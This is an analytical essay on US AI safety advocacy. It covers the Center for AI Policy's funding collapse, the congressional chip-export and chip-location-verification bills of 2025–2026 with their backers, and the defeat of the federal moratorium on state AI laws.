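In 2024 several donors each gave CAIP a six-figure sum after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its income fell by more than half, and by May it had about $150,000 left, a little over a month's costs. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were among the funders that gave nothing that year. According to Green-Lowe, some donors preferred other groups, some had lost faith in politics as a route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment. None gave him a specific criticism.

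After the Center for AI Policy closed, a former employee wrote that it had probably hired too quickly, putting people in jobs that did not suit them and leaving gaps in technical expertise. Disagreement over strategy had contributed to two early departures. The former employee also thought that donors set the bar too high for advocacy in general because they feared that a clumsy group could make AI safety a partisan issue.

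Readers of the appeal were similarly divided. One warned that when every large funder has turned a group down, small donors should suspect that the funders know something they don't. Another said that CAIP had done too little to make its work visible before asking for $1.6 million. Green-Lowe replied that he had sent this critic a 15-page estimate of CAIP's impact a year earlier. He added that donors who called other groups more cost-effective would not say how they had measured cost-effectiveness.

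A third reader suspected, though not confidently, that donors with money in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded CAIP, is a counterexample.

### What the companies can spend

To show the scale of the opposition, Green-Lowe pointed to Meta, which spent $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, enough to fund CAIP for 15 years. A former CAIP employee guessed that all groups together spend around $20 million a year on direct AI safety advocacy. The guess was based on an estimate that advocacy gets about 2.5% of some $800 million in annual AI safety spending, but the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. If the guess is roughly right, Meta spent more on federal lobbying than the whole movement spent on direct advocacy.

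Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so the comparison partly exaggerates the gap. However, disclosed figures mostly cover the lobbyists themselves, which understates the gap. Green-Lowe estimated that think tanks, support staff and media campaigns bring the real cost to between three and ten times as much.

The better-funded safety groups have mostly chosen easier issues. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which built the largest team, works on present harms as well as extreme risks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored SB 1047, has concentrated on chip security, where it has allies among the China hawks. Encode divides its effort between state bills, the defence bill and campaigning. CAIP argued that it was needed because hardly anyone else in Washington openly asked for mandatory safety rules on every large American developer. That position made its work harder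 to replace, but it also left CAIP with fewer allies, which made it harder to fund.

### Costs that no budget shows

An early, ambitious proposal can provoke opposition that outlasts it. Chilson said CAIP's bill should "SLAM the Overton window shut", meaning it should make such regulation unthinkable. One LessWrong commenter feared that promoting a bill with no sponsor would narrow the range of acceptable policies, but thought doing so was honest.

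The better evidence of a backlash concerns President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A commenter on Green-Lowe's series argued that advocates had offered technical proposals to the administration then in office, and that Republicans, who had been neutral on the subject, turned against it because the administration adopted them. Green-Lowe thought the hostility was real but shallow. He blamed advocates for pushing an order that could never be bipartisan instead of finding Republican sponsors first. Since then, the Republicans Hawley, Moran and Obernolte have all sponsored frontier AI bills, which partly supports his view.

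CAIP's bill did not rule out later proposals for similar requirements. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much as CAIP's deployment permit would have done. Mowshowitz replied that the critics denounce every AI bill in the same terms, whatever it contains. If he is right, a milder draft would have earned little goodwill.

Warnings that come too early can also damage advocates' credibility. CAIP's 2023 draft set its licensing threshold just above Llama 2, then the best downloadable model. Thomas Larsen, one of the founders, explained that stronger models might plausibly be "bootstrapped into something dangerous". Developers have since released far stronger models for download, and the catastrophe he had in mind has not happened. A congressional aide who remembered the threshold would have some reason to discount the next warning.

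Larsen reasonably argued that a licensing threshold marks where officials should start looking, and he expected to raise it as better open models appeared. CAIP did raise it, to $1 billion of training costs in the 2025 bill. But the original threshold was a poor choice for a group trying to convince sceptics that it wanted to regulate only a few companies.

Green-Lowe found that when he mentioned a ban or pause on superintelligence, he got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, so he asked for audits instead. But one reader of his appeal complained that groups that stay vague to gain access have no standing to speak plainly once they have it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) criticizes the movement for sounding the alarm before it had a broad coalition to turn public anxiety into political action. CAIP had seen the need for such a coalition, and when it closed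 it was recruiting students from 25 colleges and approaching associations of teachers and firefighters.

CAIP aimed to be ready for a crisis. Green-Lowe believed the movement had wasted its chance in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed but nobody had a bill or a lobbying network to offer. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* (2025), one of the group's last projects was estimating the cost of implementing its model bill. The next major alarm came in September 2026, more than a year after CAIP ran out of money. Keeping the staff on until then would have cost about $2.1 million. But by then Congress already had several bills that included independent testing or emergency powers, so the extra money might have bought better drafting and a few relationships in committee offices, but probably not a law.

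## Chip security bills: safety advocates and China hawks

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress to regulate American developers but never found a sponsor for its proposal. Bills to keep advanced chips out of China have sponsors from both parties, and by early December 2026 three of them were closer to becoming law than any bill on frontier developers had been. Safety advocates have a good claim to having originated the central idea of one of the three, the Chip Security Act, but most of the support for all three came from legislators worried about China. The negotiations got past their last obstacle only after a scandal involving Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips.

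### What the four bills would do

The bills treat Nvidia's chips differently according to their power. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H200 is stronger, Blackwell is a generation ahead of it, and Vera Rubin is newer still.

The GAIN AI Act, which failed in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer their powerful chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It would not have banned exports outright.

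The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for a fixed period. It would also let Congress review proposed sales of less powerful chips, much as it reviews arms sales. In the original bill, the review covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

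The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. A handful of companies supply the most advanced ones, including ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Act would press allied governments to match US restrictions on sales to China, and would extend US controls to foreign machines that depend on American technology.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, is meant to catch smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that, before export, every controlled AI chip have a way of verifying its location. Export licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or had been tampered with. Commerce and the Defense Department would then spend a year studying further security mechanisms, and Commerce could make those compulsory within another two years.

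### How Nvidia beat the first bill

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the push for the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025 its supporters urged Senate leaders to keep it in the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported that they presented it as a way to fix domestic chip shortages. That argument appealed to Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, and both companies supported the measure. Nvidia replied that it would never deprive American customers and that the rule would therefore only restrict competition abroad.

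Huang visited Washington on 3 December 2025, and lawmakers left the provision out of the final bill that week. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, described a contest between "China hawks and AI safety advocates" and Nvidia and other companies. The White House had lobbied on Nvidia's side. Banks said a year later that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the bill. That sum is about three times the Center for AI Policy's annual budget.

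Nvidia benefited both from its money and from the reluctance of many Republican hawks to fight publicly with Trump, who liked making deals over chips. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) found that the hawks kept raising concerns but mostly stopped short of challenging him. The safety advocates had joined a coalition whose strongest members in Congress would not fully press their own case.

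### From a committee vote to the defence bill

The hawks tried again on 4 December 2025, when a bipartisan group of senators proposed the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, which would halt export licences for the most powerful chips for at least 30 months (Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China*, 2025). Trump then decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In response, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December.

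In January 2026, Mast's committee approved the bill, which included a ban on Blackwell sales of at least two years, with support from both parties (The Star, *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win*, 2026). The committee later approved versions of the other two bills. It approved its version of the MATCH Act only 20 days after Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April. By AIP's count, the act had 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026).

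In July the three bills went into the Senate's manager's amendment, the package of changes that a bill's leaders negotiate before a floor debate. The Blackwell ban shrank from two years to 18 months. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had led the campaign to include the bills. A news report that Banks's office reposted called the result a "big win for China hawks" and did not mention safety advocates (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). According to the report, the administration had not yet taken a public position on the bills, and the technology industry opposed all three. Beijing denounced them within days (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

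In July the bills were in about the same position as the GAIN AI Act the previous autumn. They had senior support in the Senate but still had to get through the closed negotiations in which Nvidia had won against that act.

### The scandal and the December agreement

Early in November, news broke that Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China and suspect Megaspeed of helping Chinese firms get restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang says he never gave her confidential information. He resigned, then returned 11 days later.

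Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made legislation more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 12 November Speaker Mike Johnson said he favoured limiting China's access to Nvidia chips and saw "a developing consensus" (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). By then, lawmakers were also promoting a fourth measure, the Remote Access Security Act, to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

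Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. In May 2025, when the Chip Security Act first appeared, he had told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He told senators he believed smuggling was happening, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he declined to appear on 17 December.

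In his written statement (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), Huang argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also said that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first, which was the aim of the GAIN AI Act. When Banks reminded him that he had called that bill bad for the country, Huang said he did not remember saying so and did not know the bill's details.

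Tim Scott, the committee's chair, had agreed to the three bills shortly before he opened the hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that it was the first time he had signalled support. The most detailed account of the agreement is in Arabic, in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*Congress moves to tighten restrictions on AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Its sources described the changes as minor:

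- The AI OVERWATCH Act keeps the 18-month ban and gains provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would have officials negotiate with key allies before the government must apply American controls abroad. Companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China if they got US permission, where the earlier text would have banned the work.
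- The Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventories of exported chips.

These details could still change, because negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December. They expected to publish it within days. Both chambers must then pass the defence bill, and Trump must sign it.

Trump's position is mixed. He has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips, so the 18-month ban would mostly put his existing policy into law. Congressional review is less welcome to him because it would cover the H200 sales he approved. He is also close to Huang, whom he phoned twice during the 11 days and helped to reinstate. But once the chip bills are in the package, he could block them only by vetoing the whole defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested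 that he might have to bargain.

Nvidia has less business in China to defend than it had in 2025. It has stopped its licensed H200 sales and told investors to expect no revenue from China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the three months to October. On 30 November it also said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, intended to help detect smuggling. The scandal probably influenced the timing of that announcement more than the bill did.

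### Who first proposed checking a chip's location

The idea of verifying an AI chip's location came out of research on governing AI. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne published *Location Verification for AI Chips* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group concerned mainly with risks from advanced AI. They argued that regulators could use location data to find missing chips and decide where to investigate, and might eventually be able to remotely lock down any chip that was "misbehaving" or in a forbidden place. In December 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, published its own working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. Open Philanthropy has paid for some of CNAS's work on AI, so AI safety funding has supported part of this research even where the institution's main interest is defence.

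Both papers came before Cotton introduced his bill on 8 May 2025, but the idea did not start with them. Stuart Russell had told senators about hardware controls in 2023, and the Senate roadmap of May 2024 included a request to examine security features built into chips.

The simplest version of the check is a timed message, or ping. A server in a known place sends the chip a request, the chip replies with a digital signature that no other chip can produce, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 0.8 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 160 kilometres, so the chip is within 80 kilometres, or 50 miles, of the server.

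A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where its owner says it is, unless somebody has extracted the signing key and is answering from another computer. A slow reply, or none, is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in Shenzhen, the network may be congested, or the data centre may have no outside connection.

Cotton's text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect but does not name any. A 2025 draft amendment on the House Rules Committee's website lists ping-based location verification, on-site audits, and certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips. The ping method appears to come from the researchers. The other two address a complaint from trade associations, whose members run some data centres that have no network connection. If the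 December wording on inventories survives, exporters may be able to comply without any check on the chip itself, which would remove much of what the researchers had proposed.

Two parts of Cotton's bill fit the safety advocates' interests better than its main requirement does. One would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, much like the chip registry that Malo Bourgon had requested from the Senate. The other would require the study of further mechanisms to cover "workload verification", meaning ways to check what kind of computation a chip is doing. Officials looking for smuggled chips mainly need to know where they are. Workload verification would be more useful for finding out whether a company or government is training a dangerous model, though the hawks might also want it to detect work for the Chinese military.

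Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in a report led by the research institute RAND, explain the use that safety researchers have in mind. Governments that agree to limit frontier AI would need to check that the others were complying, for example that nobody deployed a powerful model widely before evaluating its risks to international security. The report appeared in July 2025, two months after the bill, so it cannot be a source for the bill's text.

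The sponsors gave other reasons. Senator Tom Cotton's stated aim was to keep chips from China while expanding sales elsewhere, and his announcement credited no outside researcher or group (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). A week later Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar introduced the House version, citing reports of smuggling (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling*, 2025).

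The researchers may not deserve all the credit, because Foster could have reached the idea without a think tank, or at least judged for himself whether it would work. He is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and he told Reuters that month that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology. He had been planning his own bill, which would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up.

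The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for exploring location verification, and in August an official confirmed that the government was doing so (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). Even without the bill, the administration might have imposed a weaker version by regulation. But it publicly showed interest in the idea only after the bill was introduced, and officials may have read the same papers.

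### Would the checks do more harm than good?

Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued that any mandatory location feature would create new vulnerabilities in chips that American allies also rely on. Trade associations said that nobody had tested the technology at scale and asked for years of further study.

The most thorough reply came from safety advocates at CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* points out that Nvidia had called software-based verification "technically feasible" and that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. The chip's owner would control the software, location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion, and the software could not read what a chip was computing or switch it off. The group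 also calls the demand for prior testing at global scale a trap, because nobody can test the system at that scale before it is deployed.

These replies address the fear of spyware well, but they are weaker on the general point that any new remote function gives attackers something else to try. The group's assurance that a ping would add no new hardware vulnerabilities leaves open whether the software would add any. The risk still looks modest compared with that of the security features large customers already use, which work through the same channels.

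To win this argument, the advocates defended a narrower measure than researchers had imagined. By the time the CAIS Action Fund wrote in defence of the bill, it ruled out any requirement for kill switches or for geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. Cotton's original text had no such clause and ordered a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Remote lockdown is the feature that would matter most to a government trying to stop a dangerous training run.

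### Why the bills got this far

Smuggling did more than the other three candidate causes to create the problem that the bills address, but the evidence for its scale came partly from the same research community as the remedy. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 restricted chips into China in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. Erich Grunewald of IAPS put smuggled chips at between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models. The CAIS Action Fund uses a figure of 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion. These estimates are too imprecise to persuade a sceptic, but they gave the bills' sponsors numbers to quote while Huang was still denying that there was any evidence of smuggling.

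China hawks supplied the committee chairs, sponsors and votes that researchers could not, and without them the location check would have remained a proposal in a paper. If researchers had never written about it, Cotton and Moolenaar would probably still have wanted a law against smuggling, most likely one with heavier penalties, more inspectors and more audits.

The scandal cannot have shaped the three bills much, since all were in the Senate's package four months before it, but it probably affected the last stage. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House had persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure at that stage, and in 2026 neither stopped this one. Other things had changed too, including the H200 decision, which annoyed legislators in both parties, and pressure from Senate Democrats during Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping, which Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump,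 Xi meet* (2026) covers. But Johnson and Scott both spoke up within weeks of the scandal, most likely because opposing the bills had come to look like defending Huang.

The researchers had no part in the scandal, but it made their work more valuable. The two are better seen as multiplying each other than as competing for credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law with location checks is worth 10 units more than a law with heavier penalties alone. If the defence bill has a 30% chance of including the checks, the research is worth 3 units in expectation. If a scandal raises the chance to 80%, the research is worth 8.

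For the other bills the advocates' share is smaller.

| Bill | Who led it | What safety advocates plausibly added | Why probably no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks | Lobbying support, and perhaps some votes | Microsoft and Amazon wanted the chips for themselves, and the bill failed |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton; Huizenga, Foster, Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar | The idea and part of the technical detail | The sponsors already wanted to stop smuggling, and Foster knew the technology |
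| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast, Banks | Perhaps some votes | Trump's H200 decision prompted it, and its model was the review of arms sales |
| MATCH Act | Baumgartner; Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim | Nothing visible | It extends existing controls, and its sponsors wanted to keep chipmaking tools from China |

The MATCH Act's supporters included FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group. Chuck Schumer was one of the bill's original Senate sponsors, but he had long treated AI as a matter of competition with China, so his sponsorship is little evidence that the safety witnesses he had invited to his forums influenced him.

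### Where the two groups' aims part

Safety advocates can support export controls for reasons that China hawks need not share. If only a few countries can train frontier models, fewer governments have to agree on how to limit them. A long American lead could also give the United States time to slow down and test its systems without falling behind, but the lead helps safety only if the country uses it to slow down.

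In their opening statements on 3 December, Scott said of the race with China that "Losing this race is not an option," while Warren called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She then set the disagreement aside, saying that nobody she had met wanted the Chinese military to have American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The coalition holds together because the chip bills impose no requirements on American AI developers.

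The GAIN AI Act would have helped those developers by steering more chips to Microsoft, Amazon and other American buyers, including the companies that Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to require to use less of their computing power for AI research. An advocate might accept this to keep the chips out of China, but the measure would not have slowed the companies that worried advocates most. Cotton's bill raises a similar problem, since he hoped it would let verified chips flow to more countries. The CAIS Action Fund also promises that tracking would allow wider exports to trusted partners. More computing power around the world is an odd benefit for a safety group to promote, though chips that governments can locate may be safer than the same number of untracked ones.

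The chip record shows the limits of the alliance most clearly. Bourgon wanted a registry of advanced chips wherever they were, but Commerce's record would cover only exported chips, so the government could learn more about a data centre in Malaysia than about one in Virginia. Congress could extend the record to American data centres by adding a few words to a bill, but Nvidia's largest customers would oppose this, and the hawks would have no reason to help.

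A more serious conflict concerns China. Bourgon and Mark Beall have both argued for some kind of international agreement on superintelligence. Checks on the location and workloads of chips could help enforce one, but China would have to trust them. In July 2025, before Congress had passed any chip security bill, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives over location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20. If Chinese officials come to regard chip verification as an American tool of containment, they will be less willing to accept it on their own chips under a treaty. The advocates might reply that a treaty with China is a distant prospect, and that using the technology on exported chips would at least give negotiators a tested system to discuss.

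## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

In the fight over state AI laws, safety advocates and their allies only had to keep Congress from passing a law, while supporters of the chip bills had to get one passed. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress refused both times. President Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order.

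### From a ban to a funding condition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state*. States would hold off on regulating AI while Congress wrote a single set of rules. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending bill, without federal rules to replace state laws. Preemption with no replacement was unprecedented and got further than many of its supporters expected, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted in June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the 940-page text.

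The bill moved under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but the Byrd Rule allows senators to strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal funding. Under the text his Commerce Committee released on 5 June, states would have had to pause their AI laws for ten years to get a share of $500 million in new broadband and AI funding. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this "backfired" because opponents warned that states could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme.

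### The coalition

Most of the opponents appear in two official releases, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* and its *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*:

- *State officials.* Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and 40 state attorneys general objected, mostly in defence of the states' right to protect their residents.
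- *Children's safety groups.* Common Sense Media and others feared for state laws on chatbots and social media. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to lawmakers.
- *Musicians and the entertainment industry.* Songwriters of North America and the Writers Guild of America East wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices and likenesses from AI copies.
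- *Populist Republicans.* The podcaster Steve Bannon, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis, Greene, and Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the measure. Most of them distrusted large technology companies.
- *Unions.* The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, and the dockworkers' union worried about automation and abuses at work.
- *Safety groups.* Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the AI Policy Network and the Future of Life Institute opposed it while California and New York were considering frontier bills.

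Anthropic also lobbied against the moratorium, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the New York Times, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, supported it.

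### How Marsha Blackburn changed sides twice

Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic. On 25 June she, Hawley and Paul asked Majority Leader John Thune to drop it, as PYMNTS (2025) reported. Four days later she agreed with Cruz on a five-year pause that would spare state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and artists' names, voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she agreed partly to improve the chances that Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

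The exemption covered those laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis that two LawAI lawyers published that evening, concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely not be protected. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A comma before the burden condition also suggested that it applied to every law on the list. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it simply named more kinds of exempt law. But even if a court had eventually agreed that the laws were exempt, companies could have sued in the meantime.

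Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, 30 June, and more than 130 organisations made the same argument in a letter. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes a separate campaign by Bannon and Davis. Davis phoned Bannon at eight that morning to say the compromise was worse than the original. They attacked it for hours on Bannon's show, and Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon promised Blackburn his audience's support if she withdrew, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it. At about eight that evening, Blackburn called the Cruz text "not acceptable". An hour later, she and Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to strike the moratorium.

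The Senate had 47 Democrats and allied independents. Hawley, Paul and Blackburn brought the opponents to 50, which was not enough because an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine became the 51st when she joined the amendment that night. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, also counts Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican rebels, so the opponents might have won without Blackburn if Collins and Johnson were both firm. But Collins signed on only after Blackburn had abandoned the deal, which may have made it easier for Collins to defy the party.

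Supporters hoped that Trump would endorse the provision overnight, but he stayed silent. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority. The one senator opposed, Thom Tillis, was voting against all amendments, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. The tally doesn't show how many senators had objected to the moratorium, because most Republicans gave it up only when it was already lost. A day earlier it had seemed to have the votes.

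### How much credit the safety groups deserve

That Monday, Blackburn needed a reason to think the deal had failed her and political cover for leaving it. Safety groups helped supply the reason, and Bannon and Davis supplied most of the cover. The safety groups' contribution was helpful but probably not necessary.

Safety advocates' best claim to influence is that they acted quickly. LawAI published its analysis about 30 hours before the vote, and Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead the coalition that spread the argument. According to Transformer, Blackburn might not have changed her mind without these groups, so calling their influence "marginal" understates it.

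But others also found problems with the clause. By Monday the AFL-CIO had identified another "massive loophole", that the new wording could also block ordinary lawsuits under common law. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the exemptions meaningless. Davis is a lawyer and may have spotted the problem himself, though LawAI's analysis was already public when he phoned Bannon. Blackburn had opposed the moratorium for weeks on behalf of children and musicians, so opponents only had to persuade her to return to her earlier position.

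Insiders' accounts also credit the populists. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that events "basically went down" as Davis and Bannon described them. His account is somewhat credible because he is an advocate giving the credit to others. Blackburn's office, however, disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

Transformer saw the result as a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and thought a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. Some critics of the June draft accepted the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause, which partly supports this view.

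### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in November. Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led a drive to put preemption into the annual defence bill, mainly to stop rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Some versions would have included a narrow set of federal standards. Members of both chambers' defence committees resisted, and Thune said the two sides were "kind of dug in". On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

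The safety groups' role in this fight is harder to see. In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers and others. Most of them were not safety advocates, and the defence committees had their own reasons to keep a disputed measure out of their bill, so the safety groups' influence here may have been closer to marginal.

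An executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs officials to list state AI laws they consider burdensome, for the Attorney General to challenge in court. States with such laws could also lose broadband funding, which revived the financial threat that the Senate had voted down in July. An earlier draft of the order would have applied the threat to the roughly $21 billion in the broadband programme left over after construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*.

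The executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a governor deciding whether to sign an AI bill now has to consider the cost of a federal lawsuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The order also asked officials to draft a national standard for Congress, and most proposals since then have offered federal rules in return for preemption. Blackburn published her own framework that December. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from her office, lists Bannon and Davis as supporters. In March 2026 she released a draft bill that she said would create "one federal rulebook", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*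 (2026). She had not objected to preemption itself in July 2025, when she said that Congress couldn't block the states until it passed "federally preemptive legislation".

Obernolte and Trahan followed in June with their three-year preemption clause, and Cruz and Amy Klobuchar also discussed overriding state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that Trahan's draft would be a "generational mistake" because it turned the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. By December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

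### Why blocking is easier than passing

Opponents can defeat a bill by stopping it at any stage. Supporters of preemption chose the budget and defence bills to avoid many of these stages, but some remained. If the moratorium had survived the Senate, the House would have had to approve it again. The House passed the final budget bill by 218 votes to 214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, so two more Republican defections would have defeated it. Greene had already threatened to vote no, although members who make such threats often relent.

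Opponents of preemption also don't have to agree on an alternative. Bannon, the AFL-CIO and the Future of Life Institute all opposed it, but they could hardly have written a bill together. Amba Kak says in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that everyone can easily agree "on what we don't want" but that agreeing on what they do want is harder.

Most proposals in Congress fail anyway, so advocates who claim to have blocked one should show that it was likely to pass. The moratorium was likely to pass because the House had already approved it, the White House supported it, and Senate Republicans appeared to have the votes. Few other defeated AI measures came as close to becoming law.

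Opponents of preemption also have to defeat every attempt, because supporters need to succeed only once. Even small contributions to the opposition can therefore be valuable. In a hypothetical example where each attempt has a 40% chance of passing without the safety groups and a 30% chance with them, the chance that states still have their powers after three attempts is about 22% without the groups and 34% with them.

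Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, which works against safety advocates when they want legislation of their own. The compromise defence bill that left out preemption in December 2025 also left out the GAIN AI Act, which safety advocates had supported. In response to the industry's July defeat, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million within two months to new political committees that would target AI sceptics in the midterm elections, according to Woolf.

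### What the July vote preserved

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have all enacted frontier AI laws since the Senate voted. The House's ten-year ban would have prevented states from enforcing such laws until 2035.

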